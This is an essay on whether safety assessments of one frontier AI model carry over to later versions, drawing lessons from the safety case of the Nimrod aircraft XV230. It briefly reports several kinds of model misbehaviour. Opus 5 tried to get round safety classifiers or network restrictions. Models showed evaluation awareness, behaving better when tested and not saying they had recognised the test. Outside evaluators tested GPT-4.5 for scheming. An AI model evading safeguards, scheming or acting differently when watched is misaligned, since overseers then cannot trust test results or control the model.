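# Carrying safety conclusions forward across successive frontier AI models

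## How frontier models are versioned, tested and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous capabilities and bad behavior before release and usually publish the results. They release new models every couple of months and build on earlier testing each time. Often a company argues that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than an earlier one it has already assessed. That inference may be sound, but it may also repeat a mistake from the earlier assessment or miss a relevant change between the two models.

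*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier" for systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Companies and laws use different definitions.

### Many versions from one base model

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, they train the base model further on example conversations and on tasks where good answers earn a reward. This stage shapes how the model responds, including its tendency to refuse some requests, and gives it much of its practical skill.

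A version is a trained state of a model that a company releases or serves, and a generation is a family of versions that the company sells as a major step. Each further round of training changes the weights, so one base model can yield any number of versions. The number in a product's name is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific review of AI safety, capability gains come increasingly from post-training, so two versions with the same base can differ considerably in what they can do.

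Most versions of a model are never released to customers. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards against misuse. Testers need that version because when a model refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. For its biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots and the helpful-only version and reported the highest score among them.

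Developers therefore sometimes infer from one version to another within a single release. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, the specialists who tested whether it could help with biological and chemical weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic did not compare that version directly with the final one, but expected the abilities that matter for risk to be broadly similar.

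### What a customer actually uses

Customers use a model's weights as part of a larger system. The company places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of each conversation and connects the model to tools such as web search. It also adds classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Each of these parts can change while the weights stay the same, so it can be unclear what "the model" refers to. A test result that holds for the whole system may not hold for the weights alone.

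OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request. Smaller versions of both models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on live signals, such as users switching models by hand, so a question that goes to the reasoning model one month may go to the fast one the next. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models still in service, such as o3, come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A change to a system that keeps its name is a silent update if the developer neither announces a new version nor publishes a separate safety report for the change.

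The system prompt is probably the easiest part to change. After a new version of GPT-4o flattered users too much in spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew it and adjusted the prompt of the version that stayed in service, though OpenAI said that prompts have less effect than post-training. A year later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by rewording the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. A business that uses the model through the programming interface may have a different prompt or none, in which case it gets the model's weights without that fix.

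A developer can use classifiers to turn one set of weights into two products. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about a topic such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On the API, such requests are blocked by default instead. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the behavior of the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable to build rival frontier models, and revised the published safety document to match.

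By September the layering had gone further, and one product name covered the use of three models. According to the notes to the test scores in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, when safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks.

Anthropic ran its main alignment audit, a test of the model's own conduct, on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the two share an underlying model. That inference seems reasonable, since dispositions such as honesty come mostly from the weights, and the company also ran some further checks on Fable with its safeguards on. The same reasoning does not work for misuse, because how much help a would-be hacker gets from Fable depends on its classifiers, which Mythos lacks.

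### The path to release

Most leading developers work under a safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

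Whether a model has crossed such a threshold is often a matter of judgment. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The threshold itself can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company had rewritten its higher weapons threshold since the previous release. Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification and believes that the arguments it made about earlier models under the old wording would still succeed under the new one.

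Developers first test a model's capabilities. They run automated tests of, for instance, virology knowledge, and hire experts to try to get dangerous help from the model. They also run uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and graders judge how much it adds. The results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or extra training. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that testers made too little effort. Anthropic describes eliciting a model's full scientific usefulness as error-prone even for experienced researchers. This matters even more when comparing two models, because a gap between their scores may partly reflect how hard testers worked on each.

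Developers test safeguards next, or at the same time. They send the model harmful requests, both singly and over long conversations, and try to break its protections with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. Because developers expect some protections to fail, they increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report (2025)*. For Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

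Many of these tests are regression tests, which the developer repeats on each version to find out whether anything has got worse. For example, when OpenAI compared GPT-5's fast model with GPT-4o, the new model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech, though it did significantly better on requests for illicit advice.

Alignment properties are tendencies in a model's own conduct that bear on safety, such as honesty or staying within instructions. Anthropic audits them in simulated scenarios and also monitors its staff's use of the model before release. It saw Opus 5 try to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is mostly a problem for tests of conduct rather than tests of knowledge, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic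 found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always say when it had recognised a test.

At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk. The procedure treats a new model as an amendment to an existing conclusion, because Anthropic asks the officer how the model affects the company's most recent Risk Report, which covers all its models and appears on a separate schedule.

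Developers publicly report a model's safety tests and their results in a system card, which some call a model card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares several system cards for transparency and for how far an outsider could verify them.

A safety case demands more than a system card, which is mostly a record of results. Under the definition Buhl and colleagues use, the developer must argue step by step, with evidence for each claim, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope is the part that matters for successor models, because it sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In their example sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software around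 the model, and for extra training using up to a tenth of the original computation. Once the model exceeds those limits, the developer must prepare a new case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers mostly write about safety cases at the moment of deployment, whereas teams in established safety engineering maintain them from the first design until the system is retired. Having a safety case also does not by itself make a system safe. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had one that rested on a belief that the type was "safe anyway".

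### The pace of releases

Anthropic's releases between April and September 2026 show how little time there is for this testing. The dates come from the system cards and from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Release | Where Anthropic placed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Below Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access |
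| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Beyond every earlier model |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Level with Fable 5.1 on most work |

The first two rows are 42 days apart. Anthropic is not unusual, since Free Systems' online collection *Model Cards* includes nine OpenAI models from April 2025 to September 2026. Some new versions are only slightly more capable than the last. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 157, compared with 156 for its predecessor and 160 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.7*; Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.8*). Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, praised Anthropic for admitting that the new version was only "a modest but tangible improvement".

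A full assessment, meaning every test and analysis that a safety framework prescribes, is hard to complete in six weeks. For Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five three-person teams for one biological trial and ten chemists with doctorates for another. In a third exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, worked for 16 hours, and independent experts graded the results. Anthropic ran a lighter assessment for Opus 5, using only automated tests for biology. It left out trials with human participants because it judged that Mythos 5 was the stronger model and that such trials were unlikely to change the conclusion.

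Anthropic's policy requires a new risk analysis only for a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. An older rule, which appears in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, relied partly on effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms. Outside readers also limit what they re-examine. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the 319-page system card, skips material that had changed little since the previous cards.

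A comparative claim, such as "not more capable overall than Fable 5", measures a new model against a reference model, an earlier one that has already been assessed. One release can have several reference models. Opus 5 was compared with Fable 5 on alignment and with Mythos 5 on biological weapons. Such a claim provides what Anthropic calls "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". Anthropic notes that its verdicts on automated AI research for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 relied on such a bound, while Mythos 5 needed direct evaluation because it was more capable than any earlier model.

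If a stronger model falls short of a threshold, a weaker one presumably does too, and experts' time is better spent elsewhere. But any doubts about the stronger model's result also carry over to the weaker one. Anthropic said its judgment that Mythos 5 stayed below the higher weapons threshold was much less clear than for previous models, and six weeks later it partly relied on that judgment in assessing Opus 5.

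Whether a developer can apply a conclusion about one model to the next probably depends on the conclusion. An upper limit on a stronger model's skill also applies to a weaker model, provided that the developer has ranked the two correctly. A classifier's record against jailbreaks depends on both the classifier and the model behind it, and either may have changed. Conclusions about honesty are even harder to carry forward, because being less capable does not make a model more honest.

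## The Nimrod aircraft: a safe record in place of analysis

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft that Hawker Siddeley derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. In September 2006, about eighteen months after a safety case for the type was completed, one caught fire in the air and exploded. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His main finding about the safety case was that the people working on it widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. AI developers face a similar temptation when they assess a model by reference to its predecessor, though the two situations differ in important ways.

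### The loss of XV230

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air during a routine mission over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, that the crew had two warnings of fire and smoke within 90 seconds of finishing. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and a camera operator then reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew had followed their training, but they could not reach the part of the lower fuselage where the fire had started, which had no automatic extinguishers.

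That part was the starboard No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a cramped space that held fuel pipes and a duct for very hot air. In the executive summary of his review, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had suspected that it either escaped during refuelling or leaked from a pipe or coupling. Haddon-Cave had evidence that the board lacked, and he judged an overflow during refuelling the most likely source, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

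If he was right, it is possible that nothing on the aircraft broke. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government set up after the review, rates this "at least as likely as not". The duct was designed to be hot, and the valve that let the fuel out also worked as designed. Haddon-Cave has since called the loss "a pure technical failure", by which he seems to mean only that the enemy had no part in it.

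### Three changes to a trusted aircraft

Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three modifications. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first, the cross-feed duct, in about 1969. It carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. BBC News reported from the inquest that the duct should not have been a problem at first, because the hot-air system was used only for starting engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added the supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning unit that drew its air through the same duct, so the duct was then routinely in use throughout a flight.

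The third change came in about 1989, when British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for air-to-air refuelling. JPT's *A "Normal" Accident*, a column for petroleum engineers, explains how this added to the danger. Fuel arrives faster and at higher pressure in the air than on the ground, so a tank is more likely to overfill. On the ground, the excess drops from a relief valve onto the tarmac, but in flight it blows back along the side of the aircraft, and some of it gets in through gaps in the panels covering the bay with the duct.

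The duct was a hazard from the start because it ran close to fuel pipes, and each later change increased the danger. Yet an engineer who compared the 1989 aircraft only with the 1979 one would have seen a new refuelling system on a type with a good safety record. To foresee the fire, the engineer would have had to trace the fuel's path from the valve to the duct and ask why the duct was now hot in mid-flight.

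The Nimrod's fuel leaks were a warning sign. They rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, according to JPT, but nobody analysed the trend. FlightGlobal reported the Board of Inquiry's finding that the Ministry of Defence had failed for about two decades to fully recognise the risk from leaks. Most leaks did no harm, so people came to regard them as normal. Haddon-Cave calls this "the normalization of deviance", an idea that also features in accounts of the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

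### The safety case of 2001 to 2005

British rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

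BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 "Tolerable", which turned a known gap in the analysis into an accepted risk that no one had properly assessed.

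The parts that BAE Systems did complete were unreliable too. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors:

- The authors wrote that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area. There wasn't one.
- They relied on insulation around the ducting, although some sections had none and some of the rest was in poor condition.
- They wrote that the cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. This had been true of early Nimrods, so they were in effect describing the aircraft as it was before 1979.
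- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with 3.5 leaks per thousand hours. It could refer to a single coupling, while the leak rate covers a fuel system with more than 400 of them. But if every leak came from a coupling and all the couplings leaked equally often, each would still leak about nine times per million hours. Maintenance crews could have corrected the estimate, but hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew the safety case existed.

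On 22 November 2004, a post-flight check found that part of the air-conditioning ducting on another Nimrod, XV227, had failed. A local inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts for the whole fleet, according to a minister's 2007 answer to Parliament that the forum user Da4orce copied into the thread *Nimrod Information*. New ducts would have dealt with the corrosion, but even an intact duct ran hot enough to ignite jet fuel. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", but the project team completed the safety case four months later and XV230 went on flying.

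### Why nobody looked harder

Haddon-Cave's explanation is that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so the work became a "tickbox" exercise. If the people writing a safety case already believe the aircraft is safe, they see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and have little reason to walk out to the aircraft and check whether a fire extinguisher is really there.

He also described two habits that he had found in military safety cases generally, and discussed them again in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. One, which he called "archaeology", was to dig out design and compliance documents from decades past and treat the collection as a safety case. The other was to assess an old aircraft "as designed", ignoring wear, repairs and other effects of age. In both cases engineers assess the documents and neglect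 the aircraft itself, an error that can be labelled "proven legacy design".

A long safety record is some evidence that an aircraft is safe, but it is poor evidence about rare disasters. Much of the Nimrod's record was also built up with different equipment and lighter use. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the type had been flying for over 30 years, but with permanent air-to-air refuelling for only about 12. The RAF had also begun using it more heavily in the late 1990s.

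Cost cuts and reorganisation made matters worse. In 1998 an internal team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people. Someone at a meeting that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics organisation was soon ordered to cut its costs by a fifth, just as the ageing fleet needed more care. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists the organisational causes that Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod loss shared with that of the space shuttle Columbia, including "success-engendered optimism".

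Howard Duhon, the engineer who wrote the JPT column, draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan to suggest that investigators would find muddle in almost any engineering organisation, including those whose projects went well. If so, the cuts and constant reorganisation may explain less than they appear to. The objection has less force against the findings on the safety case, because it was possible to see before the accident that 40% of the hazards were still open and that H73 was on the list. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is a strong claim about an event that nobody can rerun, but it is believable.

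### The York advice on old systems

Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York on "legacy" systems, meaning those designed before safety cases were required. As he summarises it, engineers should look for hazards, their causes and the controls on them, and work out where those controls are inadequate, rather than try to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written when the system was new. They should start from operations, where the risks appear, and ask what information the people managing those risks need.

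The York engineers also thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, because no system is absolutely safe. It should point out where risks are not yet controlled well enough and help people decide which to accept and where to spend money on reducing them, starting with the most serious. Haddon-Cave went further and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

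*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives the most useful York rule for a system that keeps changing. New regulations, new evidence and design changes can all challenge an existing safety case, and engineers must assess how each challenge affects the original argument. If British Aerospace or the ministry had done this in 1979, they would have had to ask what it meant for a duct near fuel pipes to stay hot throughout a flight.

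The review still has official standing in Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, marking the twentieth anniversary of the accident in September 2026, quotes a ministry engineering director who says the review is as relevant as the day it came out.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Frontier models and the systems around them change repeatedly, much as the Nimrod did, and someone who checks only the latest change can miss how it combines with older ones. A developer could also make a mistake much like the one about the duct by testing a model behind one set of classifiers, replacing the classifiers, and continuing to cite the test. The York advice to start from the operational end would help, because the developer would look at what customers can do with the current system before turning to its earlier reports.

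AI developers also trust earlier safety conclusions. Anthropic's weapons assessment of Claude Opus 5, for example, rested partly on its uncertain verdict on Mythos 5. Hazard H73 went from "Open" to "Tolerable" as it passed from one organisation to another, and as each system card cites the one before, a doubt about a reference model could fade in the same way. Anthropic did publish its doubt, whereas BAE Systems kept quiet about its open hazards.

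But Anthropic had tested Mythos 5. It used an earlier analysis in place of some new tests, while the people responsible for the Nimrod used a flying record in place of an analysis that nobody had done properly. Relying on an earlier analysis is much easier to defend, but it gradually turns into relying on a record if a developer keeps comparing each model with the last until the most recent full assessment is of a model that no longer resembles the one on sale.

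No frontier model has a 30-year record like the Nimrod's. A model may have a successor within weeks, so "it has always been fine" ought to be a less tempting argument. But a popular model gets a great deal of use even in that time, and a quiet launch may reassure people more than it should. The fire on XV230 was also an accident, whereas plenty of people deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards, and they learn as they go.

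A model's weights do not corrode, but this difference from an aircraft matters less if nothing on XV230 actually broke, because then the fault lay in its design rather than its age. Retraining may be harder to assess than a modification to an aircraft. An engineer with the right drawings can list everything that lies next to a duct, but further training can shift weights throughout a network, and no drawing shows which behaviors will change. Safety engineers already had a milder form of this problem with ordinary software. Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid note in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse* that engineers commonly reuse "tried and trusted" components to ensure safety, but that this is hard to justify for software because its parts interact in complex ways.

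AI developers have the big advantage of being able to test cheaply and often, whereas nobody could deliberately risk a series of Nimrod fires to find out how often fuel reached the duct. A developer can send the same thousands of harmful requests to an old model and a new one and compare the answers, so it has little excuse for relying on reputation. That applies mainly to automated tests, since trials with human experts are still slow and expensive. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of a duct. A developer could repeat such a test on every version and get the same falsely reassuring result each time.

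## What the argument from an earlier model assumes

A developer that calls a new model safe because an earlier one was safe is replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this kind of step substitution. They use it to get from a test to the real world: a model that fails a set of hacking exercises is probably bad at hacking. The step only works if the exercises resemble real hacking, so they write that assumption down as a claim of its own, which the developer must then support. The step from one model to the next needs at least six such assumptions:

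1. The reference model was acceptably safe.
2. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in any dangerous domain.
3. Its alignment properties, such as honesty, are no worse.
4. Safeguards against misuse work at least as well on it.
5. Its users, its tools and the ways people can get access to it are the same.
6. Attackers have not become more skilled, and nobody has found better ways to elicit a model's abilities.

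If all six are true, the new model is acceptably safe as well. Sometimes they plainly are. For example, a company might release a smaller version of a model that it assessed last month. The smaller version scores lower on every relevant test and behaves no worse in audits, and the company offers it to the same customers behind the same classifiers, which block just as many attacks.

Engineers in other fields would also like to rely on evidence from earlier versions of a system. Self-driving cars change all the time, and *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) notes that repeating large-scale road tests for each version seems unaffordable. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers count past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in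 *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, have some sympathy with the objection that this is too strict. A small change occasionally ruins a system's reliability, but this is rare, so the old evidence still counts for something, though it is hard to work out how much.

### How each premise can fail

If testers overlooked a danger in the reference model, comparing the new model with it won't reveal that danger, because two models with the same flaw look alike. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that evaluators often compare AI systems with people or older software that nobody formally certified. A finding of "no worse than the baseline" then means only that the two are similar, and both may be unsafe.

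Test scores may not show which of two models is more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) treats its scores for dangerous capabilities as lower bounds, since further elicitation might bring out more. If the old model scores 50 and the new one 45, the new model could still be more capable, because each score shows only the least that a model can do. Even if the new model is less capable, that helps only with dangers that grow with ability, such as assistance with weapons. A model that knows less medicine may well give worse health advice.

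A weaker model can also have worse tendencies, and the risk judgment may depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-4.5 for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal). GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, so Apollo judged the risk to be lower. But it scored higher than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had built on, so a comparison with GPT-4o alone would have suggested higher risk.

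Safeguards can weaken even when a developer reuses its methods. GPT-4.5 inherited much of its refusal training from earlier models. On a published jailbreak test where 1 is the best score, it scored 0.34, close to GPT-4o's 0.37 but far below o1's 0.87. Anyone who had taken o1 as the reference model and assumed that its resistance to jailbreaks carried over would have greatly overestimated GPT-4.5's resistance.

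The premise about users and access can fail even if the weights stay the same. A company might open a model to the public after assessing it for a few vetted partners, or connect it to a tool that runs code. More users also mean more harm from the same model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect this for accidents such as dangerous health advice, because more people encounter them. They also point out that someone can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. A new model that is unremarkable by itself may therefore make more harm possible when combined with an existing one.

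Progress by attackers undermines the reference model's own assessment as well as the comparison. Once somebody publishes a better jailbreak, the conclusion a developer carries forward may no longer hold even for the old model. Testers can't always anticipate such progress. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use a private database of software vulnerabilities to train a model further than any tester could.

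A developer can check most of the other premises before release, at least roughly. Its assumptions about future users and attackers are forecasts, which it has to keep checking for as long as the model is in use.

### Averages hide separate domains

"No more capable" often means "no more capable overall", and this is weaker than the argument needs. Take two imaginary models with scores out of 100 in three domains:

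| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New model | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

If the developer's threshold for biology is 75, only the new model has crossed it, even though the two models have equal averages and the new model scores lower in the other two domains. Cutting the new model's scores in those two domains to 45 would bring its average down to about 57, below the reference model's, without making it any less dangerous in biology.

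GPT-4.5 had this kind of uneven profile. OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model" and that it performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research, a web research agent, on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Yet it was the best at persuasion. In a game where one model tries to get another to say a codeword without arousing suspicion, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. The description "not a frontier model" gave no sign of this strength, but OpenAI found it by testing the domains separately and rated the persuasion risk as medium.

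It is unclear how finely to divide the domains. In a second persuasion game, where a model plays a con artist, GPT-4.5 persuaded its victim to pay more often than any other model did, but deep research took more money in total. GPT-4.5's strategy was to ask for only two or three dollars. The models' ranking therefore depends on whether one measures how often the victim paid or how much money the model took. Biology can be divided further too. On questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, GPT-4.5 without its safeguards scored between 0% and 59% depending on the stage. The average of about 26% hides this range, and which stages matter most depends on the help a particular attacker needs.

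### Small steps add up

A developer can also test every domain separately, compare each model honestly with the last, and still cross a danger line without a full assessment. Suppose a model scores 60 in one domain, the danger line is 100, and the developer orders a full assessment only for a "notable" gain of 10 points or more. If each of the next five releases gains 9 points over the one before, the fifth scores 105, and none of them triggers a full assessment.

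| Release | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | | |
| First | 69 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 78 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 87 | 9 | 27 |
| Fourth | 96 | 9 | 36 |
| Fifth | 105 | 9 | 45 |

If the developer compares each release with its predecessor, it never orders a full assessment, even though the fifth release is over the line. It would order one at the second release, which is still 22 points below the line, if it compared each release with the starting model instead.

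Each individual claim in the series was true, because no release was notably more capable than the one before. But the last release could still be notably more capable than the first model, because small increases add up. If each of *k* releases can score up to *d* points higher than the one before, the total increase can be as much as *k* × *d* points. Developers can't avoid this by setting *d* to zero, because test scores are noisy and two runs of the same model will differ a little.

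Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can pass and become the standard for the next trial, where the new treatment may be slightly worse again. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that comparisons of stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often had relative margins above 1.5. Two successive steps of 1.5 would permit 2.25 times the original rate of bad outcomes.

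Careless testing makes this worse, because it tends to hide differences. That usually hurts someone trying to show an improvement, but it helps someone trying to show that nothing has changed. If a tenth of the patients in a non-inferiority trial end up on the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Poor elicitation could do the same to a comparison between models, because the stronger model won't look much stronger if testers get little out of either.

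The medical remedy is to keep a fixed reference point. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original trials against placebo. For AI, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. The second baseline moves whenever anybody releases a riskier model, and developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Drift can therefore build up across the industry as well as within one company. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company judges its own small increase in risk acceptable and nobody assesses the combined increase.

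After a few releases, every new model exceeds a fixed reference model, and the comparison no longer separates big changes from small ones. A developer might therefore keep the reference model fixed between full assessments and move it after each one. In the example, it would assess the second release, at 78, and then the fourth, at 96. The fifth release, at 105, would cross the line without triggering an assessment because it is only 9 points above the fourth. A 10-point step was reasonable at 60 but is too large 4 points from the line. The size of an acceptable step has to depend on how much room is left, which can't be determined just by comparing two models.

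### A clean record and rare harm

Developers can also cite the reference model's record in use. Like the Nimrod's, this record is weak evidence about rare disasters, and a simple calculation shows roughly how weak.

If each use of a model independently has the same small probability *p* of causing some harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact answer, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than about 30. This "rule of three" gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 1,000 clean uses, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a model answering a million requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers daily.

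This method cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer relying only on a clean record would need about 30 million years without such an event to rule out that level of risk.

The total number of uses can mislead too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A chatbot may have had a billion harmless conversations, but if only 300 were with people seriously trying to build a weapon, the bound for that group is 1%. And the rule assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked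 for them. A chatbot's developer may never learn what a user did with an answer after the chat.

Clean results from deliberate testing have the same limits. A modest test gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far clean results should shift a person's beliefs, using a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a well-known public set. Suppose someone thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If the model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to about 44%, and for still rarer harms it hardly changes.

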